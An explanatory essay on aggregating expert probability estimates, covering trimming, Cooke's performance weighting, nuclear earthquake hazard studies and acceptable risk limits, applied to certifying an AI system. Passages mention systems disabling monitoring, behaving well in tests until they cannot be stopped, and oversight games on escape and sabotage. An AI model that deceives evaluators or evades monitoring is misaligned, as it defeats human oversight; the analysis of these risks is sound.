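Most research on trimming concerns calibration, not dishonesty. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) studied forecasts in which each expert gives a whole probability distribution, such as a probability for each range of possible inflation rates. It proposed exterior trimming, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, and interior trimming, which drops those in the middle.

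Suppose five economists forecast inflation, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and their central forecasts are 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 0.81 points, because it adds the disagreement between the economists to each one's own uncertainty. If their individual ranges were about right, the pool is too wide, and so underconfident. Exterior trimming removes the 1% and 3% forecasts, which brings the standard deviation back to 0.5 points. But if the economists were all overconfident, even the full pool might be too narrow. Interior trimming removes the three 2% forecasts, which raises the standard deviation to 1.12 points.

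The paper tested exterior and interior trimming on surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) reports that in the US data, exterior trimming helped with inflation, where the forecasters were underconfident, and interior trimming helped with growth, where they were overconfident.

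A certifying body could therefore cite this research to support very different figures. Exterior trimming gives the example panel 2.2%. Interior trimming gives 13.9% if the body drops only C, and 25% if it drops B, C and D. The body would need to know whether these experts tend to be overconfident to choose between the methods, and it has no record that would show this.

Taylor and Taylor combined forecasts from up to 36 teams of cumulative COVID-19 deaths in 2020 for the United States, each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They scored each combined 95% range by its width, plus a penalty if the true number fell outside it, so lower scores are better.

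| Rule | 22 states with under 1,000 deaths | 25 states with 1,000–10,000 deaths | Four hardest-hit states and the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Exterior trimming, 30% from each end | 88 | 554 | 13,255 |
| Interior trimming, 20% | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |

The median's score was roughly half the average's where deaths were few (lower is better), but 15% worse where deaths were many. In the hardest-hit places, every rule checked for calibration produced upper limits that were too low, so dropping the highest forecasts removed some that the pool needed. This evidence is suggestive at best, because that group has only five series and they overlap (the national total includes the states), but it is still a warning for a body mainly concerned with the worst case.

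Earlier studies reviewed by Taylor and Taylor are similarly mixed. Park and Budescu found in 2015 that trimming both ends beat the average and the median on general-knowledge and economic questions. Grushka-Cockayne and Jose found in 2020 that the median and interior trimming did best on the 100,000 series of a large forecasting competition. In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, a trimmed average worked better than the mean, whose ranges were too wide, or the median, whose ranges were too narrow. The forecasters in that study were hundreds of decision trees that a machine-learning program had fitted to data, and their forecasts could be checked against outcomes.

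### What the body discards with E

E's estimate could be the most informative on the panel, for example, if E has found a way around a safeguard that the other four assume will hold. A trimming rule removes estimates based only on their rank, so it drops E's regardless of E's reasons.

Satopää objects in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that means, trimmed means and medians always fall between the lowest and highest estimates. If forecasters hold different information, the figure that uses all of it can lie outside that range. Multiplying odds often gives such a figure when experts have independent evidence. The objection applies to the linear pool too, but trimming is worse because it also discards some of the information.

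Trimming also calls for caution because it can leave out most of the expected loss from certifying. If the body gives the five experts equal weight, E's estimate accounts for 88% of that loss and A's for 0.2%, and trimming would drop both.

The body might prefer to keep E's estimate but give it less weight. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, the body would certify only if E's weight were below 6.4%, about a third of an equal share. Choosing such a low weight because E disagrees with the others would effectively be trimming, so the weight needs some basis other than the estimate itself. The same problem arose with a dominant expert in earthquake studies for nuclear plants.

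### How Cooke's method sets the weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of performance weighting in the 1980s. It was first widely used in nuclear safety, and researchers have since applied it to volcanoes, ice sheets and food poisoning. Cooke (2022) sets out the calculation in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*.

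The analyst first writes test questions, usually about ten, from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts do not. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

Each expert answers with a range instead of a single number. They give a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, and the true number was 200. Averaging the experts' full distributions, and then taking the middle of the result, came much closer. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that errors in single-number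 forecasts are so often enormous that their average may never settle down, and that adding experts can make it worse. His remedy is to combine probability distributions, not to look for a better way of averaging the single numbers. (Probabilities of catastrophe can't run away in the same manner, since none can exceed 100%.)

The analyst then scores statistical accuracy. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the promised shares are p₁ to p₄, the analyst calculates

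2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

This measure is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were honest and correct would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst looks it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The second score, informativeness, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all the values that the panel considers plausible. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles this score. The score does not depend on the true answers, so an expert can raise it just by sounding more certain. To stop experts from gaining influence this way, the analyst multiplies the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, often 0.05. Within a panel, informativeness usually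 varies by a factor of less than three, while accuracy varies by factors of hundreds or more, so the product depends mostly on accuracy.

Suppose the example panel answered ten test questions with these results.

| Expert | Truth below the range | Truth inside the range | Truth above the range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 10 (5 in each half) | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 73% |
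| E | 2 | 6 (3 in each half) | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 27% |
| A, B and D | 3 | 4 (2 in each half) | 3 | 0.002 | 3 | 0% |

A linear pool with these weights gives a 14% chance of catastrophe. If C and E had swapped results, it would be 37%. If D had passed in place of E, it would be 2.1%, and the body would certify. Performance weighting therefore neither protects nor penalizes an estimate for being an outlier.

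The cut-off also encourages experts to be honest. Cooke shows that, with it, experts who answer many test questions get the highest expected weight by stating what they believe. But this incentive applies only to the test questions. An expert who has earned a large weight can still exaggerate when asked about catastrophe, because nobody will score that answer.

### How well performance weighting has worked

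The simplest way to check performance weighting is to score the weighted pool on the same test questions used to set the weights. Cooke reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting on the combined score in 53 of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, on informativeness in 56 and on statistical accuracy in 45. This check is biased in favor of performance weighting because the weights were chosen to suit those questions.

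Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, set the weights on 80% of the test questions and scored the pool on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies, a result that would occur about once in five million tries if the two methods were equally good. The gain came from narrower ranges, while the average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A World Health Organization study, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, also found narrower ranges and lower accuracy across its 112 panels, but performance weighting did better overall in only 62% of them.

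Narrower ranges are worth a small loss of accuracy to someone who must decide how high to build a flood wall, but that tradeoff is less attractive for a certifying body whose worst mistake would be to rule out a real danger.

The evidence that experts differ in skill is stronger. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in those 49 studies would fail the accuracy test at the 0.05 level. To see whether luck could explain the differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts did not differ in skill.

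Identifying the skilled experts from a short test is harder. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers set the weights using 13 of the questions and repeated this for all 560 possible sets of 13. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. On the example panel, the result could be 0.1% or 50% depending on who received all the weight.

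The method can also give a few experts most of the weight when they estimate the probability of an event. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Two surgical residents passed the accuracy test and received 93% of the weight, which lowered the range of pooled risks across the cases from 21–63% to 12–51%. If Cooke is right in Resources magazine that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, weighting the participants by seniority would not have been better.

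### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Weights from a test are useful only if skill on the test carries over to the question that matters. Cooke and Goossens (2008), who review 45 panels in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, acknowledge that analysts can rarely check this directly, because they turn to experts when they can't observe the answer. They report that skill on general-knowledge questions does not predict skill in an expert's own field. Questions from the right field can also be poor tests. In a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular past years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random.

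A study of Dutch dikes offers a more promising approach. Experts estimated the error in predictions of water levels more than 3.5 metres above the baseline, and their test questions concerned the same error at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. A certifying body could similarly ask its panel to predict results that the developer has obtained but not published, such as in how many of 1,000 trials the system tried to disable its monitoring, how many attacks by outside testers got past a particular safeguard, and how much those numbers changed from the previous model.

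These questions would show which experts understand current systems, and the answers would be hard to fake. Water at 3.5 metres obeys the same physics as water at 2 metres, but the experts on AI disagree about whether anything comparable is true of a system that can outwit its overseers. E might expect excellent behaviour in every test, because a capable system would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. In that case A and E would give the same answers to the test questions and receive the same weight, and their disagreement about catastrophe would remain. Near-term accuracy did not settle that disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament either.

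Cooke's score also cannot distinguish between the probabilities at issue. It checks whether events that experts give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and with ten questions, an average of only 0.5 answers should fall in each 5% tail. A, B, C and D disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%, and all of those lie within a single tail. An expert could score well and still be wrong by a factor of 50 about rarer events.

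If no suitable test questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to replace performance weighting with a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of opinion or giving each group with a stake an equal say. A certifying body could split the problem, using performance weights for the parts it can test, such as how often a safeguard fails under attack, and asking separately how likely the system is to mount an attack that no test has produced.

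## What happened when one expert dominated nuclear earthquake estimates?

In the 1980s, two organisations separately estimated how often earthquakes would shake the nuclear plants of the eastern United States, and their average results differed widely. One expert accounted for much of the difference. The case is the closest documented precedent for the example panel, and regulators recorded their response in detail.

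Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a government laboratory, did one of the studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covering 69 sites. The NRC attributes the study partly to the US Geological Survey's 1982 suggestion that someone assess the likelihood of large earthquakes in the East. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, studied most of the same sites. Both studies came out in 1989.

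### How an earthquake study combines experts

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the standard calculation. Some experts draw the zones where earthquakes may start and estimate how often each zone produces a significant one, and how large it will be. Others estimate how hard the ground at the plant would shake, given an earthquake's size and distance. Shaking weakens as it travels, which specialists call attenuation. For any level of shaking, the analyst then calculates

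yearly frequency = ν₁F₁ + ν₂F₂ + … + νₛFₛ,

where ν₁ is the yearly number of earthquakes in the first zone, F₁ is the fraction of them that would shake the plant harder than that level, and s is the number of zones. Repeating this for many levels gives a hazard curve.

The fraction F depends heavily on the attenuation model. Suppose a zone has one significant earthquake every 50 years, and the level of interest is 0.20g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One model predicts typical shaking of 0.05g at the plant and another predicts 0.10g, both with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm. About 1.0% of the earthquakes exceed 0.20g under the first model and 12.4% under the second, so doubling the predicted shaking makes shaking above 0.20g about twelve times as frequent. If four experts hold the first model and a fifth holds the second, averaging their estimates in a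 linear pool gives 3.3%, and the fifth expert contributes three-quarters of that.

LLNL combined its experts in much this way. It paired each of eleven experts on zones with each of five on attenuation, and produced 50 curves for each of the 55 pairs to reflect the experts' uncertainty. Each site therefore had 2,750 curves, 550 of which used the fifth attenuation expert's input. By design, the experts had little discussion with one another or with the analysts. At EPRI, teams of earth scientists described the zones, but the analysts themselves chose and weighted three attenuation models.

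### What the fifth expert changed

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which needed earthquake estimates for its own nuclear sites, compared the two studies with and without LLNL's fifth attenuation expert. DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (DOE-STD-1024-92, 1992) gives the results. For each site, DOE divided the yearly chance of shaking above 0.20g from LLNL's median curve by the chance from EPRI's.

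| Sites | Median ratio with the fifth expert | Median ratio without | Mean ratio with the fifth expert | Mean ratio without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Sites on soil | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Sites on rock | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| All except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

Without the fifth expert, the two studies nearly agreed at a typical site. The mean ratio stayed at 1.69 largely because of the Gulf Coast, where the studies differed much more.

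One expert in five could move a median curve because removing an expert can change the median. For example, dropping E from the example panel lowers its median from 1% to 0.75%.

The mean curves were much further apart than the medians because the experts disagreed more within LLNL's study than within EPRI's. DOE measured this spread by dividing the 85th-percentile curve by the median curve. At 0.20g, the ratio was about 3.5 for EPRI, 7.2 for LLNL without the fifth expert and 11.2 with him. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the means would be about 2, 6 and 15 times the medians, respectively. Even if EPRI and LLNL had identical medians, their means would then differ sevenfold, or threefold without the fifth expert.

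A single curve could also greatly affect the mean. At the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex in South Carolina, the highest of LLNL's 2,750 curves contributed 13% of the mean. On that curve, the yearly chance of shaking above 0.25g was 1 in 7.6. If that were right, the chance of a century without such shaking would be about 1 in 1.3 million.

### What the department decided

DOE's seismic working group concluded that neither study's mean curve should be used as the single estimate of hazard. LLNL's mean depended on roughly the highest tenth of its curves, and the group doubted that these were realistic, though it acknowledged that this view was controversial. It also doubted EPRI's results, because some of EPRI's teams seemed to expect fewer earthquakes than history suggests.

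The group based its method on the median curves, which were the most stable, and left the fifth expert out of LLNL's curve. DOE told each site to find the acceleration on each study's median curve at the required yearly probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and take the geometric mean of the two. To allow for uncertainty, the site then had to multiply the result by 1.80, or by 1.65 if the required probability was 1 in 5,000. If the two curves gave 0.10g and 0.12g at 1 in 1,000, the site would use about 0.20g.

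The multiplier was meant to restore some of what a mean would have included. A certifying body that switched from a mean to a median would face the same problem. The example panel's median is 1%, and any multiplier above 4.8 would change the decision from certify to refuse.

DOE had better reasons for excluding the fifth expert than his high estimates. His model fitted recorded shaking in the eastern United States particularly poorly at low frequencies, and he had since changed it, according to DOE. Reviewers of the draft standard had also questioned using results that included his input.

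Another of DOE's reasons for leaving out the fifth expert was weaker. DOE found that omitting him gave a better match to LLNL's draft revision of its Savannah River estimates, which cut the mean hazard at 0.20g by a factor of about eight. But the revision came from the same laboratory, which had asked its experts to reconsider how uncertain they were, so the match was not independent confirmation. The fifth expert was also not the main reason for the reduction. The change to his model made little difference at Savannah River, which stands on deep soil, and other experts had narrowed their ranges as well.

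DOE called its position a reasonable interim solution. For studies of a plant's total risk, it recommended running both organisations' curves separately and not relying on the absolute numbers. It cancelled the standard in 2001.

### The 1997 guidance

LLNL questioned its experts again, mainly to improve their estimates of uncertainty, and Sobel (1994) published revised results for all 69 sites. Meanwhile, the NRC, DOE and EPRI had appointed a seven-member committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz, to recommend a better method. Its 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, became the standard guidance.

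According to the report's abstract, its most important conclusion is that differences between such studies are due to procedure, not technical matters. Budnitz and colleagues are more cautious in the main text, where they write that nobody had fully explained the difference between the LLNL and EPRI studies and that the committee had not searched the two studies for errors. They count both inputs and procedures among the key reasons for the difference. The abstract's conclusion is therefore an informed judgement, and the committee did not measure how much of the difference came from procedure.

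The committee found several faults in earlier studies. Often no one person or team was responsible for the combined result. Experts had too few chances to challenge each other face to face, and many never saw what their answers implied for the final hazard estimate. Most studies also fixed equal weights in advance, without checking whether these were appropriate.

Its main remedy was an integrator, a person or small team responsible for the combined estimate. On simpler questions, the integrator reads the literature and consults specialists. On the most contentious ones, the integrator assembles a panel and leads its discussions. Panel members must act as evaluators, who weigh all the credible models, rather than proponents, who argue for one. A member who insists on remaining a proponent can lose their place.

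Each member then gives their own estimate and uncertainty, and also estimates what the whole expert community would say if everyone had seen the same evidence and joined the same discussions. The committee expected members to agree more easily on the community's view, and its trial workshops gave some support for this. Experts there disagreed about which single model they would use, but gave very similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

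A National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed a draft of the guidance, and the committee said the panel's comments showed it which issues needed more attention.

### A weight of 1/100 for an outlier

Budnitz and colleagues hoped that integrators could usually weight experts equally. They thought this was appropriate if the experts were equally credible, relied on each other's data and models to the same degree, and formed an unbiased sample of their field. They warn that if these conditions fail, one indefensibly high probability can "swamp out the impact of all the other experts".

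They define an outlier more narrowly than usual. The expert's estimate must be far from the rest of the panel's, and the expert must be unable to support it with data or reasoning that satisfies the integrator and the other members. In their example, from an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest Mercalli intensity, which means total destruction, would occur throughout the northwestern United States.

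On a panel of five, equal weighting gives each expert a weight of 1/5, even one who might agree that only one in a hundred seismologists would share their view. If the aim is to represent the whole community, the integrator "might properly assign a weight of 1/100" to that view (page 39 of the report).

If the certifying body did this to E and divided the remaining weight equally among the other four, the linear pool would fall from 11.3% to 2.1%. That is below the 4.8% break-even probability, so the body would certify.

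This reasoning doesn't justify a weight of 1/100 for every high estimate. If E has found a way around a safeguard and can demonstrate it, E is not an outlier in the committee's sense. The case is harder if E has an argument that the others find unconvincing. A, B and C think of the system as a controllable tool, so they may reject E's argument because it assumes the system is an agent. The majority would then be judging whether its own critic deserves full weight. The guidance offers some protection by requiring that the expert have every opportunity to defend the position to the panel and to outside reviewers.

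The guidance also leads integrators to examine high estimates more closely than low ones. It advises them not to spend effort reducing an expert's weight if this would hardly change the result, and a very low estimate rarely affects a mean. This saves time, but integrators may accept an unsupported estimate of 0.1% when they would challenge an unsupported 50%.

For AI, the larger difficulty is deciding who belongs to the community. E's view is more common among people who study AI risk than the Mercalli expert's was among seismologists. High estimates of the general risk were common at the Summit on Existential Security but rare among the superforecasters. A certifying body that tried to represent "the community" could reach either decision, depending on which group it meant.

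### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, who developed performance weighting, objects to the goal itself. Cooke and Goossens quote the passage about 1/100 as an example of a "census", which surveys the views in an expert community. They contrast it with "rational consensus", in which everyone agrees on a method before seeing its result. The method must test the experts' estimates against data without prejudging any expert. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke a scientific requirement.

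Under a census, an expert's weight depends on how many colleagues agree. If E is the first to notice a real danger, E's weight will be lowest when the warning is most useful, and will rise only as others come to agree. Agreement among the other ninety-nine experts would be strong evidence against E if they reached their views independently, but much weaker evidence if they all learned the same theory.

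But the committee's procedure is better than a pure headcount. Experts review the data before they discuss models, and an integrator can judge the evidence behind an estimate. In one of the committee's examples, two experts disagree because one relies on evidence that the other considers irrelevant. The integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draws a combined curve that no fixed pair of weights would produce. The integrator then has to explain the curve to both experts and publish the reasons.

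Cooke's alternative is also hard to apply to AI because there is a lack of suitable test questions. Without them, he and Goossens would fall back on goals such as a census. His objection is a good reason not to read the 1/100 as a judgement that E is probably wrong, but it doesn't establish what weight the body should use instead.

The NRC's later guidance, NUREG-2117 (2012) and its successor NUREG-2213 (2018), kept the integrator but changed the goal from representing the distribution of opinion in the community to representing the range of technically defensible interpretations. The NRC describes the same aim for the earthquake model that replaced both LLNL's and EPRI's. Under this standard, whether an interpretation is included depends on the data and reasoning behind it, so a lone expert with a good argument should fare better. Someone must still decide which interpretations are defensible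 and how much weight each deserves.

### Should regulators use mean or median hazard?

The 1997 committee let whoever commissioned a study decide whether to emphasize the mean or median hazard. The mean is better justified in theory because it is the expected yearly frequency once the experts' disagreement is taken into account, but a few doubtful curves cannot dominate the median. DOE found that the two studies' medians generally differed by less than a factor of two.

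The NRC's 1997 approach for new plants in the central and eastern United States used the median hazard, with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. The NRC had derived that probability from the median hazard at existing plants, so both sides of the comparison used medians. In 2007 it introduced an alternative based on the mean.

A threshold designed for one of these figures can give the wrong answer when applied to the other. This became an issue when Private Fuel Storage, a company that wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in Utah, sought an exemption from the NRC's earthquake rules. Opponents argued that the NRC's staff had made incorrect assumptions about how mean and median probabilities were related, both at the Utah site and at existing reactors.

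The certifying body's break-even probability comes from an expected-value calculation, so the body should compare it with the probability it believes after allowing for all its uncertainty. If it prefers the median because that is harder to distort, it needs a lower threshold to match.

Some critics thought neither figure addressed the real problem. The Association of Engineering Geologists (AEG) complained that both studies had manipulated opinions statistically "as though each expert's opinion were equally accurate". This complaint applies to a median as much as a mean, because both count every expert equally.

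### How far the comparison holds

DOE could compare the fifth expert's model with recorded shaking, and a curve that predicts violent shaking every eight years will soon conflict with those records. E's estimate, however, concerns a single deployment of a new system. The body can test E's claims about how current systems behave, but if E is right about the catastrophe, the body can confirm it only when the catastrophe happens, which is too late to be useful.

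The earthquake experts also agreed on how to calculate the hazard and could trace their disagreement to particular inputs, such as the shaking expected from a magnitude 6 earthquake ten kilometres away. An interviewer could therefore ask the fifth expert about the input that drove his results, and he could revise it without abandoning his view of how earthquakes work. AI experts have no such common calculation, but an integrator could still ask each member of the example panel which steps would have to occur before a catastrophe, and find out where A and E disagree.

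DOE could also adjust its decision more easily. It could respond to uncertainty by requiring a site to withstand stronger shaking, as the factor of 1.80 did. The certifying body may be able to attach safeguards to its approval, but it must still decide whether to allow the deployment.

Finally, regulators could correct their earthquake estimates later. The model that replaced LLNL's and EPRI's used data on earthquakes from 1568 to 2008, and Power Magazine reported that the NRC expected it to show a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking than earlier models had. Some of the earlier figures might therefore have been too low. This did not prove the fifth expert right, since he had worked on attenuation and the new model covered where and how often earthquakes occur. Even after a severe accident at one plant, people could still have strengthened the others, whereas nobody could correct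 a certification that ended in extinction.

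## How low must the combined probability be?

To decide whether to certify, the certifying body must compare the combined probability with a limit, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still certify. If the body decides by expected value, the limit is the break-even probability, which falls as the loss L grows relative to the benefit B. The table applies four limits to the example panel.

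| Rule | Combined figure | Limit 15% (L = 5.7B) | Limit 4.8% (L = 20B) | Limit 1.6% (L = 60B) | Limit 0.1% (L = 999B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 50% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Linear pool | 11.3% | Certify | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Trimmed mean | 2.2% | Certify | Certify | Refuse | Refuse |
| Geometric pool | 1.9% | Certify | Certify | Refuse | Refuse |
| Median | 1% | Certify | Certify | Certify | Refuse |

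The choice of rule changes the verdict only when the limit lies between 1% and 50%, the lowest and highest combined figures. At a limit of 0.1%, the choice would matter only if the experts became much less worried. If new tests led all five experts to divide their odds of catastrophe by 20, the median would be 0.05% and the geometric pool 0.096%, so the body would certify under either rule. It would still refuse under the trimmed mean (0.11%) and the linear pool (1.0%).

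People apply strict limits to risk in ordinary life when the gain is small. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, yet the panel's median would support certification at that same 1%. Even a 0.1% risk is not tiny when it applies to everyone on Earth, since by the arithmetic Gowers uses it amounts to more than eight million expected deaths.

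*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this a general principle, that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by alleging a large enough disaster. The essay replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for the example panel, but it would no longer work if every expert's estimate fell to one in a billion.

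### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators in other industries set numbers for acceptable risk. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) cite two from the United States, a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a frequency of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. They present both as requirements, but "target" is the safer word because their sources are a progress report on an agency goal and a staff paper proposing changes to a policy statement. The Federal Aviation Administration's design guidance for airliners is much stricter, at about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft.

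These numbers mean little without their units. A reactor exactly at the target has a 0.4% chance of core damage over 40 years, which is close to expert B's estimate for catastrophe. A hundred such reactors would have about one case of core damage per century. A country can survive that and learn from it, so a regulator can accept a limit per reactor even though an accident somewhere is quite likely in the long run. By contrast, the body certifying an AI system needs to limit the total chance that the system causes a catastrophe over its entire time in use.

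### The Compton story

The closest precedent for a limit on the risk of ending humanity comes from the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly accepted the test because the calculated chance was low enough.

Accounts of the number differ. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give a chance below 3 in 100,000. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua repeats The Guardian's figure of slightly less than 1 in 3 million. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest, so the story is weak support for any exact limit. Even the highest is 33 times lower than the estimate from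 expert A, the panel's most confident member. All three figures refer to a single explosion.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of Engels's co-authors, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation before they release a superintelligent system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Engels and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of such a system, but they propose no maximum acceptable value for it.

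Their own first step towards an estimate used games in which one AI model tries to escape or deceive and a weaker one tries to stop it. They measured ability on the rating scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. They calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger if the overseers could use a chain of intermediate models. The success rate was 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% in finding sabotage hidden in computer code and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game of secret identities. In debates it was 51.7%, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

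Tegmark put a 90% probability on a highly advanced AI posing an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). That is close to the failure rate in three of the four games. But the models were playing roles the researchers had assigned, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are simplified. Although the results show that oversight can fail badly when the overseer is much weaker, they are a weak basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

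A limit that sounds strict for one certificate can be far too loose for a regulator that issues one every month, because the risk accumulates. If every deployment has the same known chance p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n deployments is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and one deployment a month, that chance falls to 50% after 69 months. For a 50% chance of keeping control for a century at that rate, p would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

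### A proposed limit for AI

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell takes a one in ten million chance per year as acceptable for a nuclear meltdown. He sets a lower limit for extinction, which would be worse, of between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio fits a 10% risk spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year.

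Russell gave a similar figure in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year, and compared this with the background risk from asteroids. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, which is closer to the stricter end of his range.

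Both steps of the meltdown argument are open to question. Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the target for core damage that Engels and colleagues cite. Starting from that target would give a limit for extinction between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. But Russell makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many, so keeping expected deaths equal would require a limit a million times lower than the one for a meltdown. His figure might therefore be too strict or too lenient. This makes no difference for the example panel, because even 1 in 100,000 per year comes to only 0.01% over ten years of use, a tenth of expert A's estimate.

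A certifying body could also derive the maximum probability from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole. With an illustrative maximum of 1,000 expected deaths and a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

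| Hazard | Limit or target | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| Aircraft fatality rate | 1 in 100,000 | Per flight hour |
| Failure that destroys an airliner | About 1 in a billion | Per kind of failure, per flight hour |
| Igniting the atmosphere (Compton, by differing accounts) | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 3 million | Once |
| Collider disaster (Ord and colleagues' illustration) | 1 in 6.5 million | Once, for the whole experiment |
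| Human extinction from AI (Russell) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Per year |

### What AI companies and laws require

No major AI company has published a comparable limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks. None of the companies stated what combination of probability and severity it would accept or described a process for choosing one.

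Some companies specified only how severe the harm must be. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of it would be acceptable. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and set no equivalent threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

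Newer documents leave the same gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company now estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, but it decides whether to accept the risk using capability tiers, safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, but it attaches no number to "strong" or "substantially". OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but not on the probability of catastrophe.

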